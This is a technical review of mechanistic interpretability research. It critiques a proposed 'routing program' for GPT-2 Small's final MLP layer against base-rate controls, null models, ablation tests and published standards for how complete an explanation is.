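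Arora, Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues found evidence that neurons are already workable units, which weakens the case for replacing them. The two camps overlap. Goodfire published both VPD and the work by Cammarata and Tigges, and Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, doubts that MLP neurons are in superposition. The two positions are compatible if neurons are readable but the weights feeding them still mix several mechanisms.

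One test could be to apply VPD to the neuron whose Colorado and tornado modes Tigges and colleagues separated. If VPD divided the neuron's input weights into one piece for each mode, two independent methods would put the boundary between the two mechanisms in the same place. If its pieces cut across the modes, at least one of the methods would have the boundary wrong.

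## Whether neurons that fire together work together

Balogh groups neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small into a routine mainly by when they fire. Seven of them tend to fire together, and neuron 2123 tends to fire when those seven don't. Neurons in the same layer aren't connected, so this pattern comes from the input they share. It doesn't show that they accomplish anything together.

### How much exclusivity chance produces

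Balogh's exclusivity score for two neurons is the share of tokens on which only one of them fires, out of those where at least one does. In his March paper, neuron 2123 fires on 11.3 percent of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3 percent. If the two were unrelated, both would fire on 0.113 × 0.783 = 8.8 percent of tokens and at least one on 11.3 + 78.3 − 8.8 = 80.8 percent, so their exclusivity would be

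1 − 8.8/80.8 = 89 percent

The observed score is 95.7 percent, mostly because neuron 2123 fires rarely, and a neuron that fires rarely can't overlap much with one that fires often. An unrelated neuron that fired on 1 percent of tokens would score 99 percent.

Conditional firing rates are more informative. Neuron 2 fires on 78 percent of all tokens but, by Balogh's counts, on only about 32 percent of those where neuron 2123 fires. This is a strong relation, but the overlap is too large for the "hard IF/ELSE" he describes. The other six consensus neurons fire on between 15 percent (neuron 1831) and 40 percent (neuron 2600) of the tokens where neuron 2123 fires.

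Balogh also varied the activation threshold for firing and found high exclusivity at every threshold. The exclusivity expected by chance rises with the threshold too, because fewer activations exceed a higher threshold. The chance column below uses the average firing rate of the seven neurons.

| Threshold | Neuron 2123 fires | Consensus neurons fire | Exclusivity by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
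| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% | 87% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 74.5% | 89% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 50.9% | 93% | 98.5% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 23.4% | 95% | 99.3% |

The overlap between the neurons is just under half of what chance would give at the lowest threshold and about a seventh at the highest. They therefore fire together less often than chance would predict, wherever Balogh sets the threshold.

His significance test adds little to this. He reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for neurons 2123 and 2, but with 500,000 tokens, even a half-percent departure from the expected number of joint firings would be significant.

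Balogh's random groups are a better control, but they are not well matched to the real group. More than a fifth of them scored higher than the real group on exclusivity, so he accepts that the score is partly a base-rate effect, but he may have conceded too much. The eighth neuron in the random groups fired on 1 to 10 percent of tokens, less often than neuron 2123, and this lower rate raised its score by chance. An unrelated neuron that fired on less than about 4 percent of tokens would typically score higher than the real average. A fair comparison would use neurons that fire as often as the real ones.

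### One shared input can be enough

Balogh's stronger evidence is that neuron 2123 fires steadily less often as more consensus neurons fire, a pattern that no random group came close to matching. But this pattern could arise even if the consensus neurons aren't voting.

Suppose the layer's input contains one number that measures how ordinary a token's context is, and rank all tokens by it from 0 to 100. Suppose also that seven neurons fire above ranks 2.3, 6.1, 9.9, 15.1, 25.7, 44.8 and 74 respectively, and an eighth fires below rank 11.3. With these cut-offs, each consensus level has about the same share of tokens as in GPT-2 Small.

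| Consensus neurons firing | Neuron 2123 fires in GPT-2 Small | Eighth neuron fires in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 27% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 0% |
| 5 to 7 | 0.5 to 4.5% | 0% |

The gradient in the example is even steeper than the real one, though each neuron only compares the same number with its own threshold. The real neurons can't all depend on a single number. They fire on 57 to 87 percent of tokens, whereas those in the example fire on 26 to 98 percent. A few shared directions in the input could still produce most of the pattern, and Tuomi's finding in Phi-2 makes them plausible.

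Neurons that read the same input usually fire in related ways, so a departure from independence is not yet evidence of a routine. Balogh's test of GPT-2 Large unintentionally shows this. The eight neurons he tested share only their numbers with those in GPT-2 Small, as he notes in an appendix, and he leaves a proper search to future work. In the model's last layer, neuron 2123 fired on 1.6 percent of tokens when none of the other seven did and on 10.1 percent when three did. The relationship ran in the opposite direction in GPT-2 Small, but these eight arbitrarily chosen neurons were still clearly related.

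### Checking the two papers against each other

The tables in the March and April papers disagree in several places, even though both papers describe the same neurons using text from the same Wikipedia collection.

Part of the reason is that the April paper also counts activations in GELU's dip as firing. As a result, the share of tokens with no consensus neuron firing (level zero) drops from 2.3 to 0.1 percent, and the share with all seven firing (level seven) rises from 26 to 38 percent. The kinds of token at each level also change. In March, Balogh explained that the next token is easy to predict at level zero because these positions are function words such as "a" and "the". In April, function words and punctuation dominate level seven, and 27 percent of level zero consists of paragraph breaks and rare word pieces. A finding about "no consensus" tokens in one paper may therefore not hold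 for the tokens given that label in the other.

The new threshold doesn't explain every difference between the March and April papers. Balogh's April paper describes two clusters in neuron 2123's activations, a large one near 0.3 and a small one above 1.5. GELU never falls below −0.17, so the large cluster can't come from the dip. But in the March paper, only 3.4 percent of the neuron's activations lie between 0.1 and 0.5, too few for a large cluster there. The threshold also doesn't explain why the neuron exceeds 1.0 almost twice as often in April as in March. Balogh defends the cut-off of 1.0 on the grounds that it falls in the gap between the clusters and that results are similar from 0.7 to 1.5. That is a reasonable way to choose a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the two distributions differ.

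A more serious problem for the program is that most of the neurons in the "exception handler" fire about equally often with or without an exception. According to an appendix to the April paper, neuron 584 fires on 6.2 percent of all tokens and 8.3 percent of exception tokens, the largest relative increase apart from neuron 2123's. For fifteen other neurons, the ratio of the exception rate to the overall rate is between 0.98 and 1.01. The neurons might still activate more strongly on exception tokens, which a count of firings wouldn't show.

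The appendix also conflicts with the paper's main table, where the ten Differentiators fire on 35 to 88 percent of exception tokens. In the appendix, three of them (neurons 584, 2378 and 1602) fire on 8.3, 7.4 and 24.4 percent. Both tables can be right only if they use different definitions of firing or of the exception.

Base rates also matter for the Core, the five neurons that Balogh describes as fused. His evidence is their Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens where both neurons in a pair fire divided by the number where at least one does. The highest value is 0.998, which he compares with the 0.90 expected of two unrelated neurons that each fire on 95 percent of tokens. But the Core neurons fire on 90 to 100 percent of exception tokens, and two unrelated neurons that each fired on 99.9 percent would also reach 0.998. Balogh gives only this range, not each neuron's rate, so we can't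 tell how much of the similarity is due to chance.

The same measure is behind his claim that no earlier layer has a comparable group. The results of his automatic search suggest why it missed even the Core in the last layer (layers are numbered from 0 to 11):

| Layers | Exception neuron fires | Highest Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6 to 15% | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 4 to 6 | 12 to 15% | 0.13 to 0.18 |
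| 7 to 9 | 25 to 36% | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 |
| 11, known Core | 11.3% | 0.998 |

Except in the last row, the highest similarity is close to the exception neuron's own firing rate. Comparing that neuron with one that fires almost all the time would give the same result. For example, if one neuron fires on 38.5 percent of tokens and the other on all of them, their similarity is 0.385. The search probably measured how often the exception neurons fire rather than how well any group is coordinated.

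The March paper reported consensus patterns in six layers, but some are weakly supported. Layer 7 has a single consensus neuron and therefore only two levels, so its "monotonic" gradient means only that one firing rate is higher than the other. For layer 10, the table lists three consensus neurons, but according to the text there is no clear quorum.

At full consensus, average probability and perplexity lead to opposite conclusions about whether the layer does harm. The April paper also reports how often the layer changes whether the correct token ranks first. At full consensus, the layer moves the correct token into first place on 7,674 tokens and out of it on 3,530, a net gain on about 5 percent of the tokens. Balogh acknowledges the gain but still calls the layer's intervention counterproductive. Hedging could explain the opposite conclusions from probability and perplexity, since Stolfo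 and colleagues found that neurons that lower a model's confidence make predictions worse where the model is right and better where it is wrong. But rescaling the scores to lower confidence can't change which token ranks first, so the gain in first places must have another cause.

### Giving the null model the same search

Balogh's other control was an untrained GPT-2 Small, which showed no gradient. But this comparison favored the trained model. He had picked its eight neurons out of 3,072 for their firing patterns, and in the untrained model he looked at the neurons with the same numbers instead of searching for its own best candidates.

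*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains how to make this comparison fair. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" in its brain because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they had tested. To guard against similar errors in interpretability, the paper proposes running the entire method, including any search, on many networks known to lack the mechanism. If B such networks produce k results at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

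(1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 null networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a modest number is enough for a first test.

The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. The paper trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a film review's sentiment from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because the tokens themselves carry much of it and it survives a pass through random layers.

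Token lists like those behind the consensus neurons' labels need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which marked tokens had activated a feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the team gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. Random networks evidently preserve enough information about the input token for descriptions to score well.

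Still, in later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Balogh labelled neuron 2 "clausal continuation" after seeing it fire on "and", "but" and "also". A useful test of such a label is therefore whether the neuron distinguishes the middle of a clause from other positions where the same words occur.

An untrained model may also be the wrong null for the routing program, because its last layer receives an input that training has not shaped. In a trained model, that input may contain a few strong shared directions, which would make even neurons with random weights tend to fire together or in opposition. One could test this by randomising only the last MLP layer of the trained GPT-2 Small and repeating the search. If the randomised layer produced similar groups of seven and one, the firing pattern would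 come from the input rather than from anything the layer had learned.

### Removing neurons together

Interventions give stronger evidence than firing patterns, but removing one neuron at a time can miss neurons that do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
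|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 | 1 |
| A or B switched off | 0 | 1 |
| Both switched off | 0 | 0 |
| A forced on | 1 | 1 |

Removing either A or B alone has no effect, so ablating components one at a time would make both seem unimportant. Searching for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour would miss one of them, since each works alone. Forcing A on when X is 0 would show that an account with only B is incomplete, because the output would not be 0 as that account implies. In a large network, however, a backup may matter only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which intervention will expose it.

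Backups can also lie in other layers. When researchers ablate one part of a model, later layers sometimes change their output to compensate (the hydra effect). The last MLP layer is easier to study because no later layer can compensate, so any backup for neuron 2123 was already active before the ablation. Neither paper reports zeroing the seven consensus neurons together, with or without neuron 2123, which would help show whether they are that backup.

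A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects does not prove cooperation either. Suppose the correct token's score is 4 points above its only rival's, and two neurons each supply 2 of those points. Removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.11, while removing both raises it by 0.68, about three times the sum of their separate effects. Each neuron only adds to the score, and the excess comes from the softmax and the logarithm, which make the loss rise faster as the lead shrinks.

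This affects how to read Balogh's ablation of twenty neurons, where zeroing all three groups together raised perplexity by more than the sum of their separate effects. The excess could reflect a routine, the final LayerNorm or merely the shape of the loss. To tell these apart, one could add up the groups' contributions to the token scores with the LayerNorm's divisor frozen, then calculate the loss this sum predicts. If the measured loss matches, the groups combine by addition. Ablating random groups with equally long output vectors would show how large an excess is normal for the layer.

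### Trying the methods where the answer is known

A method that finds a plausible routine in GPT-2 might find one in any system. To test the standard methods of neuroscience for this kind of problem, Jonas and Kording applied them to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. They destroyed transistors one at a time, and they also had the chip's complete wiring and the state of every transistor as it ran three games. An algorithm that groups components by their connections divided the transistors into several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording also analysed joint statistics across transistors and found that many of their measures looked surprisingly similar to those from brains but did not lead to a meaningful understanding of the processor.

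"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that destroying transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a game, because a game uses nearly all of the chip at once. Wikipedia text has the same drawback for studying a transformer layer. The paper mainly recommends testing a method on a system whose workings are known before trusting it on one whose workings are not.

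*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* similarly tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The correct results for the hand-built circuits make the mixed results for the others more credible.

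Balogh's search for switches could be tested on the modular addition network that Yip and colleagues studied. Neurons with opposite phases in that network have an exclusivity of 100 percent, so the search might identify them as two branches, even though the pairs help to double an angle. If it misidentified them as routing, that would be a reason to doubt its result on GPT-2 Small.

The difficulty may lie in the idea of a circuit rather than in any particular measurement. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the central problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. The essay starts from "circuit Darwinism", the idea that training selects among circuits roughly as nature selects among organisms. The idea's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit, so the essay works backwards from the intuition that "circuits live together,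 die together" and considers how to find parts that training selects together.

This criterion would replace joint firing with a shared training history, but the two are hard to separate. In each training step, the change to a neuron's output vector depends on its activation multiplied by an error signal that is the same for the whole layer at that token. Neurons that fire on the same tokens therefore receive similar updates, whether or not they share a job. The two neurons that compute |x| share a job but never fire on the same input, so their updates come from different examples. A useful version of the criterion would have to correct for firing rates, as the exclusivity score should have done. The essay presents its own version as incomplete.

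### A test for the routing program

According to the program, the layer treats two kinds of token differently. A researcher could test this more directly than by counting which neurons fire, but would have to change the input to all the layer's neurons. Switching the seven consensus neurons on or off wouldn't be enough, because the layer's other neurons wouldn't respond.

One could use half of a text collection to find the direction in the layer's input that best separates high from low consensus. One would then move inputs from the other half along that direction in small steps, keeping everything else fixed, and record what each named group adds to the token scores. For comparison, one would also make moves of equal size in random directions, as in Tuomi's experiment. If the layer switches between two branches, the groups' contributions should change abruptly near the point where the consensus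 breaks down. If it works more like a volume control, they should change gradually.

The named groups should also matter more on exception tokens than comparable neurons do. Zeroing the Core does harm only at low consensus, but this may not support the program, because removing the whole layer also does far more damage there and many arbitrary groups might show the same contrast. The named groups should instead be compared with random groups that write equally long vectors on the same tokens. The comparison should cover both the size of each group's contribution and whether it improves the prediction. Turner and colleagues make this distinction when they score individual weights by effectiveness and helpfulness.

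Balogh names the restriction to Wikipedia as a limitation of his work. Before testing new material, such as computer code or dialogue, researchers should set the thresholds and write down which groups they expect to become active and which tokens they expect those groups to suppress. Anyone who searches the last layers of GPT-2 Medium and Large for those models' own consensus and exception neurons should also run the search on versions of those layers with randomised weights.

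## What a complete account of a layer would have to show

Even if the routing program passed these tests, it could still leave out most of what the layer does. Balogh calls the program "fully legible" but concedes that about 3,040 of the layer's 3,072 neurons remain opaque. Whether such an account is complete depends on what it is meant to explain. Researchers have proposed several standards for completeness, mostly for circuits and attention heads, but most can be adapted to an MLP layer.

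### Coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of neurons that have a description, which is 0.9 percent for Balogh's 27 neurons. But a few neurons can matter more than thousands of others, so a better measure is how much of the layer's effect on the model's predictions the description accounts for.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured this for one attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The weights fit this description. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96 percent, predicting a token draws the head's attention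 to that token more than to any other.

To find out how much of the head's work this covers, the team removed everything else. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the score of the token it attends to, and only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the rest with averages. With D for the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions,

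effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head averaged)

The result was 76.9 percent on ordinary web text and 88.1 percent on the one percent of tokens where the head matters most. Restricting only which tokens the head could read from preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore in what the head writes.

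In 2023 McDougall and colleagues knew of no description of a language model component more comprehensive than theirs. However, the 76.9 percent is the share of the effect that remains when the real head is filtered. The head's own weights still determine how strongly it attends to each remaining token, and the team acknowledges that it can't say precisely when or how strongly copy suppression occurs. Someone with only the verbal description could not reproduce that much of the effect. A head is also much easier to describe than an MLP layer. This one has one main function and about 197,000 weights, compared with 4.7 million in the layer.

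### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The same head had already appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of a single task, where it puzzlingly lowered the score of the right answer. The paper examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, such as John and Mary, and end with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". It traced the answer, "John", to a circuit of attention heads and proposed three criteria for judging the circuit. Let F be the average gap between the scores of the two names, M the whole model and C the circuit, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The symbol ∖ means "without".

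- *Faithfulness:* |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness:* |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- *Minimality:* for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Completeness is meant to catch backup mechanisms that an account leaves out. If a model has two interchangeable mechanisms and an account names only one, the account is still faithful. But removing the named mechanism from both the account and the model makes the account fail, while the model still works.

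The circuit's gap differed by 0.46 from the model's gap of 3.56, which makes the circuit 87 percent faithful. The circuit also looked complete when the team removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for damaging sets by adding one component at a time, they found some whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the team couldn't interpret most of them.

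The study also shows that faithfulness alone can be misleading. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer, differed from the model by only 0.1. This made it the more faithful circuit, but removing parts at random easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues found the backups by accident. When they removed the three main heads that copy the name, the gap shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. McDougall and colleagues later attributed 39 percent of this compensation to copy suppression. Once no head strongly copies the name, the suppressing heads have nothing to suppress and stop lowering the right answer's score.

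Every component of the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 percent of the gap. But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits and found that two could lose 20 percent of their connections with little effect.

Applying the completeness test to the routing program would raise the same search problem. Balogh's 27 neurons have about 134 million subsets, and random samples could miss the damaging ones, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

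### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Removing components can show whether an account includes the right ones, but not whether it describes them correctly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test of the descriptions. If a component represents only one property of the input, its activation on any other input with that property should work just as well. The method works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with one from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. Components that are unimportant under the hypothesis can get their activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

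The two-neuron layers that compute |x| and x provide a simple example. Suppose we hypothesize that the output depends only on the size of x. Then 3 and −3 are equivalent, so replacing a layer's activations on 3 with its activations on −3 should not change the output. The output stays at 3 in the layer that computes |x| but changes to −3 in the layer that returns x, so the hypothesis fails for the second layer. The swap distinguishes the two layers even though their neurons have identical response descriptions and firing statistics.

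Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, using a hypothesis with three parts. Testing the first part together with one of the other two preserved 88 or 84 percent of the model's performance, depending on which was added, and testing all three together preserved 72 percent. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more opportunities to fail. In a second model, the team studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the previous time. The usual simple explanation preserved 35 percent of performance, and a version with several added pathways preserved 86 percent.

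A wrong hypothesis can still pass. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't determine which one a component represents. It can also overrate a mechanism if the hypothesis leaves out whatever normally counteracts it, such as the copy-suppressing head. One of the method's developers later commented that he considered negative results its main contribution. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he no longer expects anyone to.

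Parts of the routing program are specific enough to test this way. According to Balogh, the five Core neurons push towards the same common words on every token where neuron 2123 fires strongly. If so, replacing the Core's contribution on one such token with its contribution on another should barely change the predictions. The ten Differentiators are harder to test. The program specifies that they push down wrong candidates, but not which candidates on which tokens, so it doesn't determine which tokens are interchangeable.

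### Running the description instead of the weights

A complete description should also let someone build a replacement that does the layer's job. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at something like this for the neurons that detect curves in the image model InceptionV1. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network combines detectors for edges and lines into detectors for curves. They then built their own network on the same principles, setting its weights by hand instead of copying or training them. On synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much like the originals.

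The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its description is fairly short because the detectors are rotated copies of one another. The artificial version handles colour and texture less well. Matching activations on drawn curves is also weaker evidence than running the artificial neurons inside InceptionV1 and checking whether it still classifies photographs correctly.

For an MLP layer, one could measure a replacement by how much of the layer's benefit it restores. With L for the model's loss,

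share restored = (L without the layer − L with the replacement) / (L without the layer − L with the layer)

Removing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small raises perplexity from 32.3 to 37.7. A replacement that brought perplexity down to 34 would restore about two thirds of the layer's benefit.

Balogh's program can't be tested this way as written, because instructions such as "suppress wrong candidates" don't produce a vector to add to the residual stream. He did replace the layer at paragraph breaks, but with a fitted cubic polynomial rather than his program. He reports that perplexity improved by 0.1 percent, which he regards as noise.

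A runnable version of the program would be easy to make. The program distinguishes two branches and eight consensus levels, so researchers could compute the layer's average output for each of the 16 combinations and use these averages in place of the layer. The averages would take 12,288 numbers, about a quarter of one percent of the layer's parameter count. If they restored little of the layer's benefit, the program would describe when the layer matters but not what it computes. A linear map fitted to the layer would be a useful comparison, though it needs about 590,000 numbers.

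### Shorter proofs with tighter bounds

All these tests use a sample of inputs, so they can't rule out failures on other inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into proofs that a model's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least some number b. They judged each proof by how much computation it takes to check and by how close b is to the true accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. With a good explanation, a proof can skip most of the inputs without lowering b much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

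The team trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The team used this explanation to write proofs of different lengths:

| Proof | Operations to check | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
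| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses a mathematical property of attention to show that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the inputs that combine them.

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something open, so the method is sensitive to how parts depend on each other. Suppose two components that contribute to the right answer both depend on a property y. The first contributes 5 when y is 0 and nothing when y is 1, while the second does the reverse. Their total is always 5, but a proof that uses only each component's lowest contribution can guarantee only 0, even though both minimums are correct. When Gross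 and colleagues removed a correction for this kind of shared dependence, the guarantee in the last row fell from 70.2 to 34.9 percent.

Small errors are a harder problem. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and the team could approximate each of them well. But when they assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with an MLP layer that adds numbers, where their bound was more than ten times the actual error.

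A proof based on Balogh's program would have to allow for the worst possible effect of the roughly 3,040 unexplained neurons. Computing their outputs from the weights would avoid this, but the proof would then be about as long as one that didn't use the program.

### How many explanations fit

Two accounts could each meet several of these standards and still contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

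The researchers found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. The neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in an average of 536 ways, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms.

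As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first type grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number. GPT-2 is much larger than these networks and does many more things, so it's hard to tell from the experiments whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They find it more promising to require that an explanation also account for the parts it leaves out. This would rule out many of the 85 circuits, which qualified because they worked after everything else was removed. They also consider that a unique explanation may not be needed, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics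 that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

One account of neurons 2123 and 2910 in GPT-2 Small describes them as part of a vocabulary reset, and a rival account describes them as a volume control. The two accounts make different predictions, so they are not equivalent, and an experiment could distinguish between them.

### Which inputs the account covers

An explanation may also hold only for the kind of text researchers used to develop it. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that a second "John" would confuse the model, because it finds the right name partly by detecting which one has already appeared twice. When they added a sentence that repeated "John", the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "Mary" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The prediction succeeded on unfamiliar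 text, but some heads also attended to the repeated "John", which the original analysis hadn't covered.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically discovered circuits for the same task on several types of sentence. Each circuit kept 5 percent of the model's connections. With one discovery method, a circuit found on sentences like the one about John and Mary scored −0.12 for faithfulness on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the first two names swapped. On passive sentences, the circuit found on that type scored −0.52, lower than the three circuits found on other types. These scores are too low for any of the circuits to be a good account of the task, but they show how much a small change in wording can affect a result.

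### How complete the GPT-2 account is

Balogh's decomposition reproduces the layer's output exactly because it reuses all 4.7 million original parameters, so the match isn't evidence of how much the program explains.

His ablations give a rough idea of how much the named neurons matter. Zeroing the 20 neurons in the exception handler raised perplexity by 2.1 percent, while zeroing the whole layer raised it by 16.9 percent. In terms of loss, the first effect is about 13 percent of the second. But the first figure comes from about 205,000 tokens and the second from about 500,000, and the effects of ablations aren't additive, so the other neurons aren't necessarily responsible for the remaining 87 percent. The comparison also leaves out the seven consensus neurons. More importantly, it doesn't measure how much of the 20 neurons' effect the descriptions explain, since a neuron can have a large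 effect even if its label is wrong.

Another way to estimate coverage is to ask where the layer has its effect. In March Balogh reported how much removing the layer changed the predictions at each consensus level. Multiplying these changes by the number of tokens at each level gives the following shares:

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Share of the total change in predictions | Share of the total reduction in loss |
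|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 3 or 4 | 16% | 17% | 20% |
| 5 to 7 | 74% | 68% | 61% |

The third column uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that McDougall and colleagues chose. As Balogh emphasises, the layer has a larger effect per token when few consensus neurons fire. But such tokens are uncommon, so about two thirds of the layer's total effect occurs on tokens where at least five fire. For those tokens the program contains little more than a comment that the layer's intervention does harm, so its detailed part mostly describes the remaining third of the effect.

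The on-off patterns also modestly predict whether a token needs nonlinear processing, the distinction at the centre of the account. Balogh trained a small decision tree to make this prediction from the patterns, and it was right 80.7 percent of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 74.7 percent of the time, so the tree eliminated about a quarter of the errors made that way.

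Balogh claims a complete account only of the layer's routing logic. All the coverage measurements above come from Wikipedia, and Balogh's appendix lists dialogue, computer code, poetry and legal text as kinds of writing on which the consensus neurons might behave differently. The program is therefore best regarded as a partial description of when the layer intervenes, with a few hypotheses about what some of its neurons write.

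### Is completeness worth seeking?

None of the published accounts of language model layers discussed so far meets all these standards, and in late 2025 researchers disagreed about whether to keep trying. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

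Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported this with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods when researchers studied a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin a few months earlier, Nanda had said that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, well short of full understanding, could be enough if other safety methods fill the gaps.

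*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the opposing case. It argues that fully understanding how neural networks work, which is its goal, would make it much easier to figure out what is happening in a model, and it cites the circuits in weight-sparse models as progress. Gao and colleagues, who trained those models, argue that explaining behaviour at the most detailed level requires fewer assumptions and so justifies more confidence. They concede that this work has been less immediately useful and that explaining complex behaviour is still a long way off.

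Proxy tasks are a good defence against explanations of neurons that merely sound convincing, because a method can clearly fail a test with a measurable outcome. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post critical of the new direction, warns that researchers may keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Methods that look inside a model take extra work, yet they have to compete with methods that don't look inside. Proxy tasks are also hard to design for problems that nobody has anticipated, which is where a more complete account would be most useful.

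In a November 2026 post prompted by the same concern, testingthewaters argued that the choice of text determines how hard interpretability is. The post suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It also proposes testing explanations on glitch tokens, which are rare strings that make models behave strangely, and on texts that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts.

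This argument applies to both sides of the debate, because proxy tasks and coverage figures are both hard to interpret without knowing which texts were used. McDougall and colleagues' figure of 76.9 percent comes from a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. Copy suppression might explain much less of what the head does on random strings of words, where earlier layers may be less likely to predict a repeated token.
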